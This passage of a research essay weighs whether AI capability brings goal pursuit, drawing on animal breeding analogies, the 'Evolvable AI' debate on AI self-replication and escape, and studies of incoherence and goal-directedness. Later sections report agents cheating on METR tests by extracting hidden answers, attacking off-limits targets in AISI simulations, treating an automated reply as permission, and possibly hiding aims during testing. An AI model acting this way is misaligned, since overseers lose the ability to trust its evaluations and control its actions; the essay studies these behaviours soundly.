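Other traits seemed to change as well. Trut reported white patches on the head in 12.4 per cent of the tame foxes, compared with 0.7 per cent of the others, and curled tails in 9.4 per cent compared with 0.8. The famous floppy ears were hardly more common, at 0.23 per cent compared with 0.17. Belyaev and Trut took these changes as evidence that selection for tameness alone produces the domestication syndrome, a cluster of features found in many domestic animals.

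In 2019 Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and two colleagues challenged this interpretation. They traced the founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s, decades before Belyaev began, show friendly foxes with white patches. Some of the supposedly new features therefore already existed, and could have become common by chance in a small breeding population. Lord's team also found little evidence that domestic species in general share the cluster of features. Defenders of the syndrome dispute this, but both sides agree that the foxes became tamer.

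A later test is more relevant to intelligence than the changes in ears and coats. Brian Hare and colleagues found that fox cubs from the tame line followed human pointing as well as puppies did, and better than unselected foxes, although nobody had bred them for this skill. They may have paid more attention to people because they were less afraid, in which case a change in fear raised their score on a test of ability.

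From the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred one line of rats that made few errors in a maze and another that made many, until their scores hardly overlapped. Lloyd Searle later gave both lines a variety of other tests and found little sign of a general difference in learning ability. The "bright" rats were keener on food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, and the "dull" ones were more nervous of its mechanical parts. Tryon had apparently selected partly for drive when he was trying to select for intelligence. A developer who rewards an AI agent for finishing tasks has the same difficulty, because a finished task may reflect skill or persistence.

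Working dogs are the best evidence that people can separate intelligence from drive through breeding. A hunting wolf looks, stalks, chases, grabs and kills. Border collies stalk and chase sheep but rarely bite them, retrievers pick up birds without killing them, and good flock-guarding dogs do almost none of this to sheep. A Finnish team that tested about a thousand dogs of 13 breeds found differences in activity, self-control and persistence at an unsolvable task, but no significant differences in memory or logical reasoning. The tests may have been too crude to detect any. Breeds overlap a great deal, and in a survey of more than 18,000 dogs, breed accounted for only about 9 per cent of the differences in behaviour between individuals.

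These dogs are a better animal model than orangutans for LeCun's employee who doesn't want the boss's job, because people produced the dogs' temperaments on purpose. The results are weaker evidence that drive can be absent altogether, since all of these dogs get hungry.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, by the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. The paper defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone imposing it.

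Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that their distinction is close to the one between domestication and blind selection. He published a shorter version of that essay as a letter in PNAS in July 2026. The two sides agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is.

Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of ecosystem selection. Over many generations, parasites appear, followed by parasites of those parasites, but the programs never leave their closed environment. Müller and colleagues think some current techniques are gradually moving towards ecosystem selection, and their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It keeps an archive of AI agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. The agents can also improve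 their own ability to write code. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests, which are standard programming benchmarks.

Müller and colleagues object that animal breeders mostly chose traits that don't affect control, such as coat colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Belyaev's fox experiment partly addresses this objection because he selected for manageability itself, but he didn't also try to make the foxes cleverer than their keepers. Boudry points out that chess computers have become far better than grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak reassurance about agents that can use the internet.

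They also doubt that anyone controls the selection. Many people can copy and modify a model once its weights are public. Even if its maker selected it for obedience, a platform may prefer versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may prefer versions that evade filters. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers likewise bred crops and dogs, often without a plan, and that having many selectors with different tastes makes it less likely that every AI will become selfish. He blames the resulting harms on people with bad intentions, not on blind evolution.

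That distinction is less clear in biology than in his argument. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that domestic species are those under human control, because such species arose through more varied relationships with people. A species can adapt to life around people without anyone choosing its traits. AI systems could too, if users kept the systems that suited them and no one checked what other traits those systems had.

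The sharpest disagreement is about how much people can observe of the AI systems they select. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which can miss rare catastrophic failures. A model that fails disastrously once in a million tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of completing a trial of 100,000 tasks without such a failure, but a hundred million uses would produce about a hundred disasters.

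Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this carries some risk, but says that animal breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing about genes. The difference in scale matters, however, because a developer may deploy a misjudged model millions of times, whereas a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog.

He also argues that language models only appear to deceive. A moth's genes spread if the false eyes on its wings fool predators, while a deployed model gains nothing from fooling anyone. This difference matters for whether the model has a drive, but much less for selection, since a model that wrongly looks safe in tests gets released whether or not it is really deceiving anyone.

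### Which practices resemble breeding

Most current practice is breeding, though with varying degrees of control.

| Practice | Who decides what gets copied | What would bring it closer to open selection |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which trained version to release | The developer | Releasing versions without examining their behaviour |
| Automated search for better prompts or agents | Tests that people wrote | Letting the agents write the tests |
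| Competition between commercial models | Customers and companies | Rewarding results when nobody sees how agents got them |
| Public models that anyone can modify | Many separate users | Copying and modification by the models themselves |
| Agents that copy themselves without permission | Nobody | Copies that vary and go on spreading |

Agents that copy themselves without permission are the most worrying case. Müller and colleagues cite preprints reporting that AI systems have replicated without an explicit prompt, and have copied themselves by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that this behavior didn't result from evolution. For selection to begin, the copies would have to differ, pass on their differences and survive for many rounds, and those that spread better would have to leave more copies.

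If self-replicating AI systems escaped, efforts to remove them could make matters worse. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison and thinks such an escape will probably happen eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the escaped ones. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

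According to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three authors think people must keep absolute, centralised control of AI reproduction. Such control is hard to reconcile with public models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators assess how far a whole agentic system can evolve, with measurable limits that would trigger controls.

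Even under open selection, AI systems would inherit traits differently from animals. Genes don't pass on what an animal learns, but when developers build a new model on a trained one, the new model keeps much of what the old one learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the old theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquire, and distinguishes it from Darwinian selection among existing variants. It adds a third process, in which agents decide how much effort to spend searching for improvements. In the Price equation, learned changes enter through the second term. A habit of persistence could therefore spread from version to version even if it didn't make models more likely to be copied.

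Escaped AI systems would also start with the traits that people had given them. A reader of Boudry's essay made this point with the example of feral dogs, which descend from domestic animals and still behave differently from wolves. Biologists likewise find that life in the wild doesn't simply reverse domestication. So if AI systems began to reproduce on their own, feral dogs would be a better guide to their early generations than wolves.

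## What measurements on AI models show

Researchers can also compare AI models with one another. If goal pursuit comes with capability, models that solve harder problems should also pursue goals more persistently. The published studies test this indirectly, by measuring how consistently models fail, how fully they use their abilities, or how often they break the rules of a test.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

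Hägele and colleagues, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, wanted to test his survey's finding on AI models themselves. They asked whether very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. An AI with a wrong goal should make the same mistake whenever it meets the same problem, while a muddled one should make different mistakes. They therefore gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

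error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, shows how this works. An agent has to fix a reported fault in a software project, and automatic tests check the repair. Hägele and colleagues scored each test 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and defined the error as the average squared distance from a full row of 1s. For three imaginary agents this gives:

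| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the same five of ten tests every time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test half the time, at random | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test nine times in ten, at random | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The best agent in the table is also the most incoherent. If an agent passes each test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. The measure describes what kind of errors an agent makes, not how many.

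The main experiments used three frontier models from the summer of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, along with the open Qwen3 family. Besides SWE-bench, the models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and questions about AI risk, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. For multiple choice, the researchers split the error using the probabilities a model gave each option. Three versions of the split gave similar results.

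Their most robust finding was that, in every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

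Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence, because it divides variance by the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Bigger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of small models. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of small models, though the researchers call that trend noisy.

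They also trained small networks of different sizes to copy an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

The researchers therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing in training, because a more capable model will learn the wrong thing more accurately, and consistent error could come to dominate. They believe their own tasks did not have this problem.

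### Whether incoherence measures goal pursuit

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes how that paper defines incoherence, as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model almost never fails, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. That label would not be reassuring if the model's goals conflicted with ours. Under the same definition, a rock or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

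The critic also objects that bias can come from lack of ability. The small networks strayed from the optimiser's path because they were bad at the task, not because they were pursuing some other goal. And a model hiding its aims during testing might look friendly and incoherent until the tests were over.

The critic says the paper's abstract is selective in what it emphasizes about model size. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, larger models were less incoherent on four of the five groups of questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest. A commenter answered that the frontier models show no clear pattern in either direction, and the critic softened the wording of the post. In their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the researchers now call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent", which is fair.

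One of the researchers replied under the critique and conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing, especially in the blog post, overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The study had measured only whether errors agree across separate attempts, not how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

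The commenter who defended the paper made a better case for its relevance than the paper does. Suppose that as AI improves, it becomes good at achieving goals in general before training has settled which goals it should have. Such a system would pursue its goals competently, so its failures should be consistent. In a small example, a game-playing agent learned to travel reliably to the right instead of collecting the coin it was meant to reach. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against this picture. The critic was not persuaded, because a deceptive system would also fit the data.

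Neither of them discussed how persistently a model pursues a goal. The agent in the last row of the table pursues its assigned goal successfully in nine of ten attempts, and its incoherence of 0.9 comes entirely from the other one. Most of the paper's results therefore aren't evidence about whether capability and goal pursuit rise together.

The questions about disconnection are more relevant. Sonnet 4 answered one of them differently almost every time the researchers asked. If the model had a settled wish to keep running, its answers would probably have been more consistent. This is also weak evidence, because what a model writes about being disconnected may differ from what it would do as an agent with something to lose.

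### Willingness to use an ability

Counting how many models reach a given goal mostly measures their capability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure goal pursuit separately. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, so a weak model that uses all of its ability scores higher than a strong model that uses only part of its ability.

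They put this into a formula:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

R is the model's actual result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R\* is the result it would get if it fully used its abilities. For example, if the model builds a 17 cm tower, random choices build a 15 cm tower, and the model would build an 18 cm tower if it fully used its abilities, its score is 2/3.

The difficulty is finding R\*. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent. One measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by 1 cm, while the average of sixteen is off by about 0.25 cm, so a model trying to build the tallest tower should measure repeatedly.

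In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of a single block. The researchers recorded its errors, then simulated 10,000 tower choices made with errors of that size. The average height of the chosen towers is R\*.

In other tasks, the model had to split blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The researchers broke each of these tasks into smaller jobs in the same way. In the spring of 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times at each of three difficulty levels.

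Most models did not fully use their abilities, even with five blocks or fewer. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than the others when they also had to decide what to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

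The ranking of the models stayed much the same from task to task. It also roughly matched how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. Goal-directedness therefore looks like a fairly stable property of a model, though the prompt could shift it a little. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

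Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness was not strongly related to how well the models did on the tasks or on the separate jobs. This is the closest measurement so far to a correlation between capability and goal pursuit, and it favours the view that the two need not go together.

This result is weak evidence. With eight models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.7. The formula also creates a small bias against finding a link, because a model that does well on the separate jobs by luck looks more capable, which raises its R\* and lowers its measured goal-directedness.

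The researchers also left out reasoning models, because these kept inventing the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. Developers train such models heavily with reinforcement learning, so the study misses the systems most likely to have developed goal pursuit. The scores also measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following a habit from training, such as keeping its answers short.

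The separate jobs resemble the intelligence tests that patients with auto-activation deficit can do well on, because in both cases someone else has already decided what needs doing. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short job takes less goal-directedness than a long one, and their results fit that assumption. A model that fails to combine its abilities may instead be bad at planning, which is a lack of capability, not of goal-directedness. But Everitt and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed.

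### A general factor and an agentic one

Developers and testers publish far more benchmark scores than measurements of goal pursuit. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in these scores with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats the search on the remaining variation.

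One component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. A model that is good at science questions tends to be good at programming, mathematics and games. Psychologists find a similar general factor in human test scores.

A much smaller component was of borderline statistical significance. High scores on office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio raised a model's score on this component, while high scores on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics lowered it. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI attributed this to Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents.

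The method forces the components to be uncorrelated, so their lack of correlation isn't evidence that agentic skill is independent of general capability. The smaller component shows only how much better or worse a model is at agentic work than its general level predicts. Agentic benchmarks also contribute to the general component, where SWE-bench has a weight of 0.23, not far below the 0.30 of the science benchmark GPQA. These benchmarks don't measure willingness, since an agent can fail at office work because it gives up or because it can't read the spreadsheet.

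Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and companies pay to develop each one. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world. If goal pursuit is separate in the same way, a company could build a capable model that is less agentic than its rivals, but only if it chose to do so.

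The size of the general factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released in the year after March 2023, when companies were mostly making models larger. It explained only 64 per cent among models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but that group contains just four models, so the fall could be due to chance. Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three with another that found one.

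### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Testers have also reported that models pursue goals in unwelcome ways. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

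The estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. They also make it hard to say whether more capable models cheat more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model that cheated most was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, that model ranks as the most capable. Finding a hidden answer takes skill, so neither rule is obviously right.

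METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

In September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a more direct comparison by running OpenAI models through a simulated security test in which some targets were off limits. The filters that normally block such activity were switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on off-limits software in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

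These figures look like a steep rise in goal pursuit with capability, but completing an attack takes both willingness and skill:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × success rate of attempts

If all three models had been equally willing, trying in 30 per cent of runs, and their attempts had succeeded 0, 21 and 97 per cent of the time, their completion rates would have been 0, 6.3 and 29.1 per cent. That is almost exactly what AISI found. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also saw Astra engage more often in other unsanctioned activity, such as posting from fake accounts. But we can't tell from the completion rates alone how much of the increase is due to skill.

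Unlike the older models, which never asked for permission, Astra often did so before acting. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. An agent that asks first is easier to control, so the most capable model was both more likely to overstep and more likely to give a person the chance to stop it. Help Net Security also reports AISI's main caveat, that a model may act differently if it notices that its surroundings are simulated.

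The measured difference between models can depend heavily on what is counted. In 122 test runs in July, AISI found 19 cases of agents going beyond the limits of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the 19 cases fell in only 10 runs, and most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Treating them as 19 independent observations would greatly overstate the difference between the models.

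In December, AISI published newer results from a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The models had only an objective and no suggested route. A mistake in the set-up gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, and no security staff were there to respond.

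The agents in this test were told to break in, so it can't show whether they would exceed their instructions, but it does show persistence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, against 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra, the less capable model, kept going longer because it needed more time, so duration alone is a poor measure of goal pursuit.

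### Why the comparisons are weak as correlations

Even if all these tests measured goal pursuit well, comparing released models would be a poor way to learn how it depends on capability, because the models come from a handful of companies. AISI's September comparison covers three models from one company, and Everitt and colleagues' eight models come from three companies. Models from the same company share data, methods and often the same pretrained base, so they resemble one another in ways unrelated to capability. If eight related models carry about as much information as five independent ones, an observed correlation of zero between capability and goal pursuit is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.88 to 0.88.

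Release date can also inflate the correlation between capability and persistence, because newer models are better at nearly everything and developers have also been training them to work alone for longer. If capability and persistence each correlate at 0.9 with release date and have no other connection, they will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Krakauer makes the same point about benchmarks, where correlations are inflated because early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, much as they would be if rocks and living creatures were mixed in one sample.

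Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that the figure depends heavily on the range of models tested. Benchmarks correlate more strongly when the models span many years, since almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. A wide range of training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, has the same effect.

Statisticians can try to remove the influence of date. If the observed correlation between capability and persistence were 0.85 in the example above, the correlation among models of the same date would be

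(0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.21

A small error in the 0.85 would change this result a lot. If the figure were 0.80, the result would be about −0.05. A dozen or so models are too few to tell the two cases apart.

Reinforcement learning is harder to account for because it can strengthen skill and persistence together, as with the agent that retries a failed bug fix. A model that has had more of it may be both more capable and more persistent, even if capability didn't produce the persistence. Researchers who want to know whether capability by itself brings goal pursuit should compare models that had equal amounts of this training, though outsiders rarely know the amounts. Researchers who want to predict what companies will release shouldn't adjust for the difference, because companies will go on using reinforcement learning.

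The tests may also become less reliable as models improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong goal may find it useful to behave well. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour mildly reassuring, since it was easy to see and OpenAI had itself reported incidents. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Measured rule-breaking could then fall as capability rises, even if the underlying tendency to break rules stays the same or grows.

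Comparing saved copies of one model from before and after reinforcement learning would remove the differences between companies and most of those between dates, but the earlier copy would be hard to test. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it might fail Everitt and colleagues' block tasks without understanding that it had a goal. Researchers would first have to get it to attempt the task, for instance by showing it transcripts of other agents, and those transcripts would also show it how persistent to be.
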